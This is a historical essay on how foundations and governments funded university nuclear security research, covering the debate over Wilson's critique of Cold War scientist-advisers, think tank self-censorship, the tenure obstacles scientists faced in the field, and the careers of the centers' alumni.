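In the 2000s, the MacArthur Foundation set out to spend about $50 million on independent scientific advice about security. It supported university centers and paid for a new office at the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Washington. MacArthur wanted this office to be "politically-neutral", and to bring university research to officials and tell researchers what officials needed to know.

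The argument for neutrality is that a member of Congress who distrusts advocates may still listen to someone with no stake in the outcome. Reviewers who examined the program for the MacArthur Foundation in 2007 thought the office could become an important source for politicians near the center, especially early in policymaking. It had already done well with a task force on the reliable replacement warhead, a new design the government wanted to build to replace older ones. The task force included experts from the university centers, and a House appropriations subcommittee cited its report.

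Neutrality also limited the office. The reviewers expected it to hold back on some controversial issues that academic experts wanted to be involved in. Prominent researchers respected the office but relied on their own contacts in Washington. The reviewers thought influence depended on personal trust between an expert and a decision-maker, and that an intermediary could introduce the two but not keep the relationship going.

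### The insider

Bethe believed that scientists had a duty both to serve the state and to tell the public when the state's policies had become unwise or dangerous. *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005) describes his life in those terms, from designing nuclear bombs for his adopted country to warning presidents and the public about them. An insider knows the secret facts and can argue against a bad idea before officials have committed themselves to it. If that fails, the public has a reason to listen to a critic who has seen the evidence.

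Some citizens turned to insiders such as Bethe. *Stopping Sentinel*, a history of the campaign against the missile defense system that President Johnson approved in 1967, describes a letter to Bethe from a Seattle man named Mack, who had read that interceptors might go near cities. The proposed base was five miles from the center of Seattle. Mack worried that adding short-range interceptors would make a "thin" defense look like a "thick" one, which the Soviet Union might find more threatening.

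Confidentiality constrains inside advisers. In *Advice and Dissent*, which Frank von Hippel wrote with Joel Primack in the early 1970s, the chapter "Advising or Legitimizing?" describes how officials publicly misrepresented confidential advice about Sentinel and its successor, Safeguard. An adviser whose advice is misrepresented can keep quiet and lend his name to a policy he opposed, or speak up and risk losing his access. Garwin spoke up, and von Hippel writes in *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* that this was probably a significant reason why President Nixon abolished his science advisory committee in 1973.

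### The scientist with a goal

Von Hippel became chairman of the Federation of American Scientists in 1979. When the Reagan administration argued that the United States had to be ready to fight a nuclear war to deter one, he joined the Nuclear Weapons Freeze movement, a popular campaign to stop the arms race. According to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), he concentrated on ending nuclear tests and the production of fissile material for weapons. His Princeton program also worked openly toward disarmament.

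A contributor to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (1969) wrote that "deeply held convictions" and objective analysis were "eminently compatible". Nearly everyone who studies weapons policy favors some outcome, and a scientist who admits this lets readers look for bias. Scientists with a goal may also think of research that others would not. Someone who expects nuclear weapons to stay, for example, has little reason to spend years on a method for verifying that a government has dismantled a warhead.

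### Wilson's case against the insiders

In *Strange Stability* (2025), Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson argues that Cold War arms-control insiders protected the arms race they claimed to restrain. These "R&D elites", as he calls them, advised the government and warned the public about its weapons, but also worked for the companies and laboratories that developed those weapons. He said in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, that whatever else they disagreed about, they always argued for more research and development.

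Part of Wilson's evidence is that strategists wanted to protect their missiles before they had a theory of strategic stability. In the usual history, theorists worked out the idea first and then advised governments to put missiles in hardened silos and submarines. Wilson also found that strategists later applied the theory loosely, often to defend policies they preferred for other reasons.

They also used it to argue against disarmament. They said a world without nuclear weapons would be unstable, because nobody could verify that the weapons were gone and the first country to rearm would have a great advantage. Wilson points out that this argument suited the organizations that developed weapons, but it may still have been right. Researchers have tested their methods for identifying warheads only on simple objects, so the objection about verification had some basis.

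Wilson's other evidence comes from letters, committee records and contracts. His best-known example is Bethe and Garwin's 1968 *Scientific American* article against missile defense. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a reader's account of Wilson's book, recounts that the two physicists had submitted a draft in favor of the system and that the magazine's editors pushed them to turn it into a criticism. The article made them models for later scientists who wanted to challenge the government and did not know that the two men had contracts with weapons makers. Wilson sums up what such advisers wanted as "development without deployment," which let them oppose building a system while still favoring the research that might improve it.

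Publishers Weekly (2025) called the book "a sharp puncturing of Cold War mythology" and quoted one of the scientists telling a student protester in 1974, "I don't think finding ways of killing people is necessarily bad for society." The bookseller Abbey's reprints an endorsement by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, who wrote that the defense complex had "effectively co-opted" the scientists. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so his praise shows only that one well-qualified historian found the argument convincing.

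### The replies

In January 2026 Wilson repeated his charges against Bethe and Garwin in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The magazine then published several replies. Von Hippel defended the two men's integrity, and Garwin's son Tom accused Wilson of "false and incoherent vilification". The historian Barton Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, checked some of Wilson's documents and raised objections that readers can assess for themselves:

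- In 1960 the president's science advisers wrote that there "may be valid arguments" in a passage about Nike-Zeus, an early missile defense. Wilson dropped the "may".
- Wilson wrote that Bethe recommended spending $335 million on missile defense that year. Bernstein finds Bethe's letter ambiguous and thinks he may have been supporting a cut of $63 million.
- Wilson quoted accurately from an 18-page report of 1965, in which a panel of advisers favored more research. He left out a warning near the beginning that deploying a defense might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage".
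- In July 1969 Garwin wrote to every senator to oppose Safeguard. He stated on the first page that he had contributed to the concepts behind it.

The last of these most weakens the accusation that Garwin hid his work, because he had described that work to a hundred senators. Bernstein also doubts that Garwin consulted for any outside defense contractor after about 1952. But Garwin's employer, IBM, also did military work, so a lack of outside contracts would not make him financially independent of the Pentagon.

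Bernstein is less effective on Bethe. He asks why Wilson assumed that money shaped Bethe's views, but he does not deny that Bethe had financial ties to defense contractors. He also objects that Wilson first admitted it was hard to say why the physicists accepted the magazine's changes, then suggested that they had calculated how to look like opponents while remaining insiders. This criticism is fair because the documents under discussion do not record such a calculation. The government has now closed Bethe's papers on national security grounds, so other historians cannot check the most important letters unless Wilson releases his copies.

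Bernstein was answering the article, and the book covers many more people. His corrections weaken the claim that Bethe and Garwin deceived the public more than they weaken the claim that advisers who criticized missile defense also helped keep it in development. The 1965 report supports the second claim even with the warning restored, because the panel still recommended further research. Bernstein suggests that this could have been a compromise between members who disagreed.

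### How much of this applies to the university centers

Most of Wilson's evidence concerns government advisers from the 1950s to the 1970s, and the university centers were only starting as that period ended. Some of the advisers, including Garwin, Thomas Schelling and Jack Ruina, were also involved in the centers. The centers adopted the advisers' idea of strategic stability, and those at Harvard and Stanford also kept their assumption that nuclear weapons would remain.

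The Ford Foundation's endowment was supposed to free Harvard from government contract work, and there is no sign that the foundation earned anything from new missiles. Stanford's center later had closer ties to the weapons laboratories through some of its co-directors and fellows. These ties could discourage criticism of the laboratories, but they are not evidence that anyone changed a conclusion because of them.

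Some members of the centers acted in ways that Wilson's theory would not predict. Franklin Long, who founded Cornell's program, lost the chance to direct the National Science Foundation because Nixon learned that he opposed the development of missile defenses. Physicists who pledged to boycott the Strategic Defense Initiative turned down research money as well as opposing deployment. Theodore Postol made a failed accusation against scientists at Lincoln Laboratory even though the laboratory helped pay for his program at MIT.

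Garwin's later work fits the theory better, since in 2000 he opposed one kind of missile defense and recommended another. But he may have recommended the second because he thought it would work better. An honest engineer could give the same advice as someone protecting research budgets, so Wilson's pattern is hard to prove from recommendations alone.

*How Soviet and US Scientists Helped End the Cold War Nuclear Arms Race* (Physics Today, 2026) gives a more favorable account of physicists, though the three physicists who wrote it were describing their own achievements. It covers disarmament work in the 1980s and 1990s, after most of the events in Wilson's book, so both accounts could be true.

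The centers have at least supported people who criticize their tradition. Wilson held a fellowship at Stanford's center, according to Harvard University's *Benjamin Wilson*.

### Forty-five think tanks

The best evidence about how funders affect nuclear experts today comes from think tanks. For *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris looked up the funding of 45 of the world's top-ranked foreign affairs and national security institutes. They also interviewed think tank analysts and grant managers. All 45 institutes acknowledged receiving money from companies that make nuclear weapons, from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, or from both.

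In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, a summary of the study, Egeland and Pelopidas reported that open censorship was rare, though one analyst said that a major funder had intervened and ended a whole project. Most of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves, and several feared that bold proposals, particularly for disarmament, would frighten funders away. Egeland and Pelopidas thought the most important effect came earlier, when donors decided which institutes and questions to support, a choice that could make later interference unnecessary.

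A grant manager at a company that helps make nuclear weapon systems said the company gave money to improve its "brand" and hoped recipients would hesitate before saying anything harmful to it. The manager had little interest in the research and would have gone elsewhere for "substantial, solid analysis".

The interviews are good evidence that self-censorship happens, because analysts gain nothing by admitting it. The funding survey is weaker evidence that the money causes it. Every institute in the sample took money of this kind, so there was no comparison group. The definition was also broad, and would apparently cover a small grant from the foreign ministry of a country that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons as well as a large one from a missile manufacturer. Most institutes don't publish the size of their donations, so Egeland and Pelopidas could not test whether bigger donors have more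 influence. They acknowledged this, and said they did not think that all work with such funding was poor or biased.

Their study can't show how common self-censorship is at universities. A tenured professor keeps his salary when a grant ends, and an endowed center can survive offending a donor. But the one- or two-year fellows who did much of the work at Harvard and Stanford were more like think tank analysts, because they soon needed another job and often another grant. Universities also depend on donors for new projects, so a donor's choice of questions could matter as much there as at a think tank.

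### MacArthur and stability at low numbers

Judith Reppy of Cornell and Catherine Kelleher, a political scientist, ran a project on Global Zero, the proposal to eliminate all nuclear weapons. A Carnegie Corporation grant to Kelleher paid for the early work, which included a course in the Italian Alps and a book published in 2011. In 2015 they asked the MacArthur Foundation for money to continue. By their account, its staff told them to change the subject from nuclear disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers".

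Stability at low numbers and disarmament call for different research. Suppose a surprise attack could destroy 95 percent of a country's weapons. A country with 2,000 would have 100 left to retaliate with, but a country with 100 would have only five. Someone studying stability would ask how to protect those few weapons so that neither side was tempted to attack. Someone studying disarmament would ask how to check that the last weapons were gone and what to do if a country started to rebuild them. MacArthur asked a legitimate question, which governments would have to answer on the way to zero, but it treated a small arsenal as the goal.

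No MacArthur record of the conversation has been published to compare with the applicants' account, and the staff may have had practical reasons, such as wanting results within a few years. Still, this is a clear case of a funder steering research without changing its conclusions. It also shows that a donor can narrow the debate in the way Wilson describes without profiting from weapons. The foundation's evaluation of its own nuclear program, published in 2021, found that the number of weapons in the world had not changed significantly between 2015 and 2020.

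Other funders have tried to keep their support private. The conservative Smith Richardson Foundation paid for a Cornell political scientist's book on Russia's wars in Chechnya, and a program officer asked him not to acknowledge the support. Readers therefore could not consider whether the money had influenced the book.

Government funders can also offer data that foundations can't. The political scientist Jason Lyall used a Pentagon grant and declassified records to study air strikes in Afghanistan and Iraq, and found that insurgents attacked more often and more lethally in places that had been bombed. After one briefing, some listeners were excited that the insurgents' reactions were predictable enough for the Air Force to use in choosing targets. They offered him nearly current data if he would run his analysis for that purpose, but he declined.

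### The quarrel over Koch money

Charles and David Koch, who owned one of the largest private companies in the United States, distrusted big government and American wars abroad. Between 2015 and 2019 their foundations gave about $25 million to university research centers on international security. In 2017 Harvard and MIT accepted a $3.7 million grant.

The foundations also offered to support Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor whose work on the cost of American wars they admired. Kreps served on the committee that ran the peace studies institute Long had founded, and she offered to use her contacts to get a grant for the whole institute. Reppy, for whom the institute is named, answered in effect "over my dead body" and quoted Long's warning that people who lie down with dogs wake up with fleas. Long had been willing to take money from fortunes that had done harm, but only after their founders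 had died, and both Koch brothers were still alive.

The committee sided with Reppy. Some members had heard that the Charles Koch Foundation attached political conditions to its gifts, or that its representatives took part in seminars at the centers it funded. They disagreed about whether taking part in seminars was bad, since the representatives might learn something.

Steven Miller of Harvard's center defended taking the money, arguing that it would otherwise go to scholars who might be less competent or less scrupulous. The argument is reasonable for a scholar who would write the same things anyway. But it would also justify accepting money from almost any donor, and it assumes that the recipient is scrupulous.

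Long's rule makes some practical sense because a dead founder can't intervene in a professor's research, but it doesn't prevent intervention by a foundation's living staff. John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur had been dead for more than thirty years when their foundation's staff asked Reppy and Kelleher to change their project. Nobody has shown that the Koch grants altered any findings at Harvard or MIT, where some scholars already thought the United States should fight fewer wars. As with think tanks, the grants could have an effect by helping those scholars hire more people.

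### Whether a declared goal makes analysis worse

Nobody seems to have compared the error rates of analysts who declare a goal with those of analysts who don't, but the cases that other experts have checked suggest the difference is small. Cornell's antiwar study of the bombing of Indochina earned a good reputation even at military academies, and outside physicists upheld the MIT critics' method for judging the Patriot missile. The Army, which had no declared goal but had an interest in defending the missile, had to lower its own figures. These are all well-known cases, though, and people may have forgotten advocates' studies that turned out to be wrong.

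A policy goal can distort an analysis most where data are missing. Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser who opposed Sentinel, told Time that critical facts about the attacking missiles and the defense were unknown. "So we just pick some numbers that seem rational," he said, and use them to support whatever point is convenient. Supporters of Sentinel could do the same. The best protection is to publish the assumptions so that opponents can substitute their own numbers. This works for estimates of a radiation dose or a plutonium stock, but less well for judgments about how the Soviet Union would have reacted.

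Advocates are also easy to dismiss. A reader complained in a letter to Physics Today that von Hippel's account of the end of the arms race gave no credit to Presidents Reagan and Bush. The reader conceded that von Hippel and Harold Feiveson might have corrected the record on two American missiles, one of them the Pershing II, but objected that von Hippel had not mentioned the Soviet missile that the Pershing II was meant to counter. Such a complaint about the choice of facts can be justified even if every calculation is right.

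Some critics reject an analysis because of who wrote it, as Gregory Koblentz did with Postol's paper on the Syrian sarin attack. Postol's record was a good reason to check the paper carefully, but it could not show whether its computer model was wrong.

Congress has sometimes listened to both advocates and neutral advisers. House appropriators used the neutral task force's report on the replacement warhead, and they also cut the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership after Princeton's experts worked with advocacy groups against it. These cases show that an expert can have a declared goal and still be heard, but two cases are too few to show which approach works better in general.

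Readers are worse off when they don't know about a writer's interests. Anyone who reads Princeton's plutonium estimates can find out that the program wants disarmament and check the figures with that in mind. The senators who received Garwin's letter in 1969 knew that he had helped develop the concepts behind Safeguard. If Wilson is right about Bethe's contracts, the readers of *Scientific American* in 1968 had no such information.

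## Why academic careers in this work were hard to build

The centers could pay a physicist to study weapons policy for a year or two, but an academic career usually depends on tenure, a permanent appointment that a professor wins or loses after about six years. At most American universities, the decision starts in a department, whose senior members read the candidate's publications and ask outside specialists in the same discipline for their opinions. A research center can support a candidate but usually cannot grant tenure.

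### Too little physics, too little theory

A young physicist who spends three years estimating another country's plutonium stock from public data may write the best study of an important question and still look like a weak candidate for tenure in both physics and political science. Officials may use her estimate, but the physics behind it is decades old, and a physics department will compare her with people who have discovered something new about matter or particles. A political science department will ask which theory about governments her estimate tests and whether other political scientists could use her method.

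Frank von Hippel said in Physics Today's *MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions* (2003) that physics departments "do not see nuclear weapons policy analysis as physics" and that molecular biologists took the same view of biological weapons policy. Many physicists advised the government, but few taught weapons policy or did unclassified research on it at their own universities. He knew of no new U.S. faculty appointment in the field since the end of the Cold War. Clifford Singer, who directed the arms control program at the University of Illinois, said that scientists doing interdisciplinary work had difficulty getting tenure.

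Both men ran programs that were about to receive money for new posts, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But job titles at MIT support their account. Five of the ten people listed as faculty of the MIT Security Studies Program in 2003–04 had doctorates in science, engineering or mathematics. Four of those five were research staff, whose jobs usually last only as long as their grants. The fifth, Theodore Postol, was a professor, but in a program on science, technology and society rather than in physics. Four of the other five faculty members were professors of political science.

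Allison Macfarlane, one of the research staff, earned her doctorate in geology in 1992. By 2004 she had held fellowships at Radcliffe and at the Stanford and Harvard centers, taught geology and women's studies at George Mason University, and been an associate professor of international affairs and earth science at Georgia Tech. Although she may have chosen some of these moves freely, her record suggests that a scientist in this field could find plenty of short-term jobs but had to keep looking for the next one.

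The evidence about political science is less direct. In the MIT Security Studies Program's *Annual Report 2005-2006* (2006), retiring director Harvey Sapolsky praised his successor, Barry Posen, for training students to succeed on "the academic battlefield." Sapolsky wrote that Posen loved to build theories and tear them apart, but also understood that policymakers needed practical advice. A student who wanted a professorship had good reason to concentrate on theory.

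### MacArthur pays for professors

Money for the field was also getting scarcer. A fall in technology stocks had reduced many foundations' assets, and in autumn 2001 the W. Alton Jones Foundation and the Merck Company Foundation stopped funding international security. The MacArthur Foundation asked experts and other funders what it should do, and many recommended strengthening university centers.

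In 2003 the MacArthur Foundation announced the Science, Technology and Security Initiative, a six-year, $50 million program of scientific advice. Nine universities shared about $12.4 million in the first round, mostly as three-year grants. Georgia Tech, Cornell, Princeton, Illinois and Carnegie Mellon planned to use theirs for tenured posts, and agreed to keep paying for the posts if MacArthur stopped. A tenured professor may stay for thirty years, so these universities were accepting nearly all of the eventual cost. The grants let them hire someone without first taking a salary away from another subject.

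Accounts differ on how many tenured posts the initiative would create. Physics Today reported five in March 2003, apparently one at each of those universities, but later that year the foundation promised ten. By then Princeton's grant had grown from $1.35 million to $1.95 million and now covered two posts. When the MacArthur Foundation later made follow-up grants worth nearly $8 million, it mentioned two tenured posts at Georgia Tech as well. If the other three universities had one each, the total was seven. The foundation's descriptions of its grants don't account for the remaining three, so ten was probably the target for the whole initiative and five the number that universities had agreed to by March.

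MacArthur also promised 100 positions for mid-career scientists and postdoctoral researchers. Some of the mid-career positions would last only three months. By 2007 the foundation's reviewers were describing the goal as 100 new professionals in the field. That is much harder, because a physicist can fill a three-month policy research position and then return to the laboratory for good.

Many recipients spent the money on existing positions. Harvard, for example, used its $946,000 to continue six fellowships. Cornell, however, created a new post, which its Peace Studies Program shared with the Department of Science and Technology Studies. That department studies how science and society affect each other, so its professors had less reason than physicists to consider weapons policy outside their field.

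### What the reviewers found in 2007

The 2007 review, which also covered the foundation's neutral office in Washington, drew on earlier assessments of individual grants, data from the universities, searches of news databases, and interviews with policymakers about one nuclear issue and one biological issue. The reviewers estimated that the initiative would reach 60 to 70 percent of its goal of 100 by the end of the grants, and thought its designers might have expected too many faculty posts. Most of the new people worked on nuclear weapons and space, subjects MacArthur had supported for years.

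According to the MacArthur Foundation's summary of the review, science and engineering departments seemed unpromising for junior scholars in this field, and even tenured ones might feel out of place there. The reviewers thought public policy schools were more likely to create tenured posts. This makes sense because such schools already employ people from several disciplines and have to find ways of comparing them. Princeton's two new posts were in its school of public and international affairs.

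Carnegie Mellon had an entire Department of Engineering and Public Policy, and its follow-up grant supported nine faculty projects involving 26 doctoral researchers. But these projects were mainly about protecting Americans from terrorism, such as cleaning up after a dirty bomb, so they did little to replace lost expertise on arms control. At Cornell, Judith Reppy said in 2003 that the peace program had no doctoral candidates studying nuclear weapons.

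Many of the graduate students the initiative supported doubted that they could stay at universities, because permanent jobs were scarce. The reviewers noticed that a technical doctorate keeps its value far longer in policy work than in academic research. People in Washington still regard a physicist as one after five years of policy work there, but a physics department would treat those years as a gap in research. Students who left for policy jobs would therefore have found it hard to return to academia.

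The estimate of 60 to 70 percent was a projection from the universities' own data, and the published summary gives no separate figure for tenured posts. The review also came too early to settle the main question, which was whether departments would keep the people MacArthur had helped them hire. An assistant professor hired in 2003 or 2004 would not normally have come up for tenure until about 2009. Without a comparison group, the reviewers also could not tell how many of the new researchers would have entered the field anyway.

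Science departments are sometimes open to this work. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Our People* lists Areg Danagoulian, whose group tests ways to identify warheads, as an associate professor of nuclear science and engineering. His papers describe new instruments and experiments, which engineers can judge by their usual standards. They would find it much harder to judge a study of whether a treaty is worth signing. Scientists who work on policy problems probably have a better chance in their own departments when the problem also requires a new device or measurement.

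MacArthur also helped start the Jefferson Science Fellowships, which avoided the tenure problem by borrowing scientists from universities. Fellows worked at the State Department for a year and could then advise it part-time for another five. Sixteen served in the first three years. The program gave diplomats access to working scientists, but it created no university jobs for people who wanted to study weapons policy full-time.

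It is unclear how many of the initiative's tenured posts still exist. MacArthur's announcements and the summary of its review don't list the people who got them, and neither the foundation nor the universities seem to have published a later count. A post can also survive but change subject, because when the first professor leaves, the department may prefer a successor whose research is closer to its own.

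### Cornell's unpaid $30,000

An endowment should protect a program when its subject goes out of fashion. In 1978 the Ford Foundation foresaw that Cornell might lose interest in its Peace Studies Program, so it made its endowment conditional on a yearly contribution from the university, starting at $30,000. Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, accepted and told McGeorge Bundy that the university would also look for more endowment money.

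Cornell's yearly payment was a large part of the plan. At a common payout rate of 5 percent a year, the endowment, $750,000 including Cornell's share, would have produced $37,500. Cornell's yearly payment would have raised the program's income to $67,500, somewhat less than the $80,000 a year it had received under Ford's first grant. Without that payment, the program would have had less than half its old income while prices were rising quickly.

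Cornell never made the payments. After Reppy found the commitment, a vice president, Robert Barker, warned in a 1983 memo that the university might be "delinquent" because it had not looked for the extra endowment money either. Later appeals to the administration failed. Cornell's center for international studies gave the program some office space and administrative help, but both shrank over time.

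Ford's letter was ambiguous about how fast the $30,000 should grow. It mentioned both inflation and the growth of the university's budget, and the budget grew much faster than inflation. Even if the payment had only kept up with inflation, it would have been nearly $150,000 a year by 2025.

The foundation could have threatened to ask for its money back, but it doesn't seem to have enforced the agreement. After the Cold War, it shifted its attention to social justice and education in the United States. Donors who have moved on to other subjects have little reason to check whether an old promise was kept, and their new staff may not know about it.

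### MIT loses its scientists

MIT's program shows that a center can also outlast its scientists. The MIT Defense and Arms Control Studies Program's *Annual Report, 1985-86* lists Jack Ruina, a professor of electrical engineering, as director. The program's *Annual Report* (1996) still described a faculty that "includes natural scientists and engineers as well as social scientists." The program used the same words in 2003–04 and in the MIT Security Studies Program's *Annual Report 2004-2005* (2005).

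The next year's version mentioned "social and natural scientists and policy analysts," without the engineers. On its website, the MIT Security Studies Program now describes its senior staff as "social scientists and policy analysts." The staff lists changed at about the same time as the wording:

| Academic year | Faculty and senior researchers listed | Those with doctorates in science, engineering or mathematics |
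|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | 10 | 5 (Forden, Lewis, Macfarlane, Postol, Williams) |
| 2004–05 | 10 | 3 (Lewis, Macfarlane, Williams) |
| 2005–06 | 9 | 1 (Williams) |

Cindy Williams, the last of them, was a mathematician who studied defense budgets and military pay, so by 2006 nobody on the list had a doctorate in physics or engineering. Yet in 2003 MacArthur had given MIT $2.1 million, the largest of the nine university grants, to expand its technical group over three years. The lists cover only the program, so some of the group may have continued their work elsewhere at MIT. The program gave no reasons for the departures.

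The job titles suggest why the program did not replace them. A political science department usually has a vacancy it wants to fill when a professor retires, but there may be no vacancy when a research scientist on a grant leaves. Ruina and George Rathjens had both retired from teaching by 1996. The technical group that year included five visiting fellows, two of them on the staff of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Meanwhile, the political science department hired Taylor Fravel, a China specialist, as an assistant professor. He has directed the program since 2019.

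The program's interests also changed after the Cold War. It took up ethnic politics and military intervention, and by 2006 it was co-sponsoring a working group on counterinsurgency, a subject it could study without physicists. It still calls the combination of technical and political analysis a special feature of its work, but that is harder to justify when its description of the senior staff includes no natural scientists or engineers.

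MIT has since opened a Center for Nuclear Security Policy, whose first director is Vipin Narang, a political scientist. Its first senior fellow, Pranay Vaddi, was in charge of arms control at the National Security Council under President Biden, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Early Warning Spring 2025 Newsletter* (2025). The MIT Center for International Studies lists Rachel Whitlark of Georgia Tech's school of international affairs and Heather Williams of a Washington think tank among the new center's outside affiliates. These four give MIT more expertise on nuclear strategy and government, but they don't replace the physicists who measured Patriot misses. Danagoulian also belongs to the Center for International Studies, but as co-director of its program on Eurasia.

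### After MacArthur

In late 2020 the MacArthur Foundation decided to stop funding nuclear work. The subject had been one of its "big bets" since 2015, with the aim of ending the production and stockpiling of material for nuclear weapons. In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, Valerie Chang, who ran the program, said that neither the foundation's grants nor the state of the world offered a "line of sight" to that goal. MacArthur set aside a final $30 million to spend by 2023, and the centers at Stanford and Harvard were among the recipients.

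That was a hard test for university programs to pass. A student who started a doctorate when the big bet began in 2015 might have finished just as MacArthur decided to leave. The foundation could reasonably conclude that the world was no closer to giving up fissile material, but five years was too short a time to judge whether the programs it funded had produced a new generation of experts.

Five private foundations supported MIT's program in 1995–96: Carnegie, Ford, MacArthur, Ploughshares and W. Alton Jones. When MacArthur was leaving the field, Inside Philanthropy named only Carnegie and Ploughshares as remaining leaders. Among newer donors, the Stanton Foundation pays for two or three nuclear fellows a year at MIT, and Longview Philanthropy supported the University of California's boot camp when federal money stopped. This funding helps with training, but fellows still need jobs when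 their year is over.

The federal government withdrew money too. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's Minerva program, which had awarded $46.8 million for university social science the year before. It also fired most of the staff of the United States Institute of Peace, which had funded doctoral fellowships, and had officials at the National Science Foundation search active grants for words such as "barrier" and "systemic". These cuts fell more directly on political scientists than on physicists, but they may affect both, because a center that loses social science funding has less to spend on seminars and fellowships that natural scientists also use.

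The scientists with the most secure positions are probably those whose ordinary research would have earned them a professorship anyway. Mykel Kochenderfer, Stanford's next scientist co-director, already has a post in aeronautics, and Danagoulian has one in nuclear engineering, so neither depends on a security center for his job. A young scientist who wanted to follow them would have to meet an engineering department's standards first and fit weapons policy around that work.

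## Where fellows and graduates went, and what can be credited to the centers

Permanent university jobs were scarce, so many of the people the centers trained went to work in Washington. By 1982, 35 percent of Harvard's research fellows had done so, or about 50 people if the center took in its long-run average of 16 new fellows a year. None of the five centers seems to have published a full count of its alumni by employer since then, so the evidence is mostly individual careers.

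### The destinations

| Destination | Example | Connection with a center | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Gloria Duffy | Fellow at Stanford | Deputy assistant secretary of defense |
| Weapons laboratories | Rob Forrest | Fellow at Stanford | Sandia National Laboratories |
| Advocacy groups | Edwin Lyman | Postdoctoral researcher at Princeton | Union of Concerned Scientists |
| Think tanks | Michael O'Hanlon | Student of Frank von Hippel at Princeton | Brookings Institution |
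| Universities | Scott Kemp | Doctoral student at Princeton | Professor at MIT |
| Posts abroad | Shen Dingli | Postdoctoral researcher at Princeton | Professor at Fudan University, Shanghai |

Alumni abroad could use their contacts to help former colleagues. In February 1994, Shen hosted a meeting in Shanghai of Chinese, Indian and Pakistani participants on limiting nuclear weapons in South Asia. It achieved little. The Chinese officials told the Indians and Pakistanis to talk to each other, and the Indians wanted to discuss American hypocrisy.

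By 2007, the MacArthur Foundation's science and security program had directly supported about three dozen graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The foundation's reviewers found capable graduates of the university centers working at advocacy groups and think tanks. Young scientists often used a job at an advocacy group as a "way station" while they decided whether to leave science.

Industry is the hardest destination to document. The reviewers thought students working on biological and computer security might find jobs with private companies, but gave no numbers. The centers' publicity mostly features officials and scholars. The MIT Security Studies Program's *Alumni Profiles*, for example, added 19 people between September 2017 and December 2022, but the list does not include totals by employer. Someone who left the field after a year, or went to work for a missile manufacturer,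 is probably less likely to get a profile.

Starting with experts and checking their biographies for fellowships would also miss people. The 2025 missile defense report by Lamb, Grego and colleagues for the American Physical Society includes ten short biographies. None mentions a security fellowship at any of the five centers, although Steve Fetter, one of the ten, had held fellowships at both Harvard and Stanford.

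### Careers in and out of government

Ashton Carter earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Oxford in 1979 and worked on weapons policy for Congress and the Pentagon before he joined Harvard in 1984. He was directing its center by 1991. He ran international security policy at the Pentagon from 1993 to 1996 and was secretary of defense from 2015 to 2017. Harvard gave him colleagues and a place to work between government jobs, but he had moved from physics to policy before he arrived.

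Fetter's interest in policy also came before his fellowships. In Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History*, he says many of his physics professors at MIT, including several Manhattan Project veterans, worked on policy problems. Henry Kendall, who supervised his undergraduate thesis, had co-founded the Union of Concerned Scientists. Fetter finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 1985, worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and went to the University of Maryland in 1988 after his two fellowships.

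Fetter took part in the 1989 Black Sea measurement of a Soviet warhead. He wrote his own software to match the gamma rays with the materials that emitted them, which he had learned to do in his doctoral research on radiation doses. He worked at the State Department in 1992 and then became a special assistant to Carter at the Pentagon, where he worked mostly on North Korea. Between 2009 and 2017 he spent five years at the White House science office. The fellowships gave him time to work on arms control, but his technical training came from Berkeley.

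Kathleen Hicks, who had no background in physics, was deputy secretary of defense, the second-highest job at the Pentagon, from 2021 to 2025. She joined the department in 1993 and was already a senior official when she received a doctorate in political science from MIT in 2010. Her studies may have made her better at the work, but they did not start her defense career.

William Perry, the former Pentagon official who helped direct Stanford's center, returned to the Pentagon in 1993 and was secretary of defense from 1994 to 1997. A list of Stanford's people in high office should count him separately from fellows such as Duffy, because he had already held a senior post when the center recruited him.

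### Von Hippel in the White House

Frank von Hippel joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in September 1993 as deputy to Jane Wales, who handled security there. When Wales told Vice President Gore's national security adviser about the appointment, he exclaimed, "But he has an agenda!" Von Hippel concedes in his interviews with Kurokawa that the adviser was partly right.

Von Hippel had wanted to work on missile defense and a nuclear test ban. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, kept him away from both. Its staff would "forget" to tell him about meetings, and an Energy Department official who forwarded him the notices was threatened with an FBI investigation. Von Hippel suspected that Robert Bell, the council's senior director for arms control, was responsible. Bell had once organized a Senate hearing to discredit one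 of von Hippel's proposals.

Von Hippel achieved more on subjects that interested the council less. The Energy Department wanted its laboratories to help Russia protect highly enriched uranium and plutonium from theft, but the talks had stalled. While standing in for the ambassador who led the American side, von Hippel took his Russian counterpart to lunch and learned that the Russians thought the Americans wanted access to their weapons plants. When he explained that work could start with civilian material, the talks began to make progress.

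The first demonstration took place at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. American laboratory staff helped the institute install locks, fencing and detectors, and the Russian navy liked the results enough to invite the Americans to its own fuel stores. But von Hippel noticed that people did not always use the equipment. Someone waved him and his backpack past a detector at the entrance to a building that contained weapon-grade uranium. Fetter recalled similar treatment at the institute.

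Von Hippel also used simple arithmetic in a dispute over an experimental breeder reactor in Idaho. Its supporters told him that closing it would cost more than running it, because removing the fuel would take over three years. He added up the planned removals and found that they totaled more fuel assemblies than the reactor held. The supporters then admitted they had planned to replace the old fuel with fresh fuel. The reactor closed in September 1994, after von Hippel made his case to Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary through the president's science adviser.

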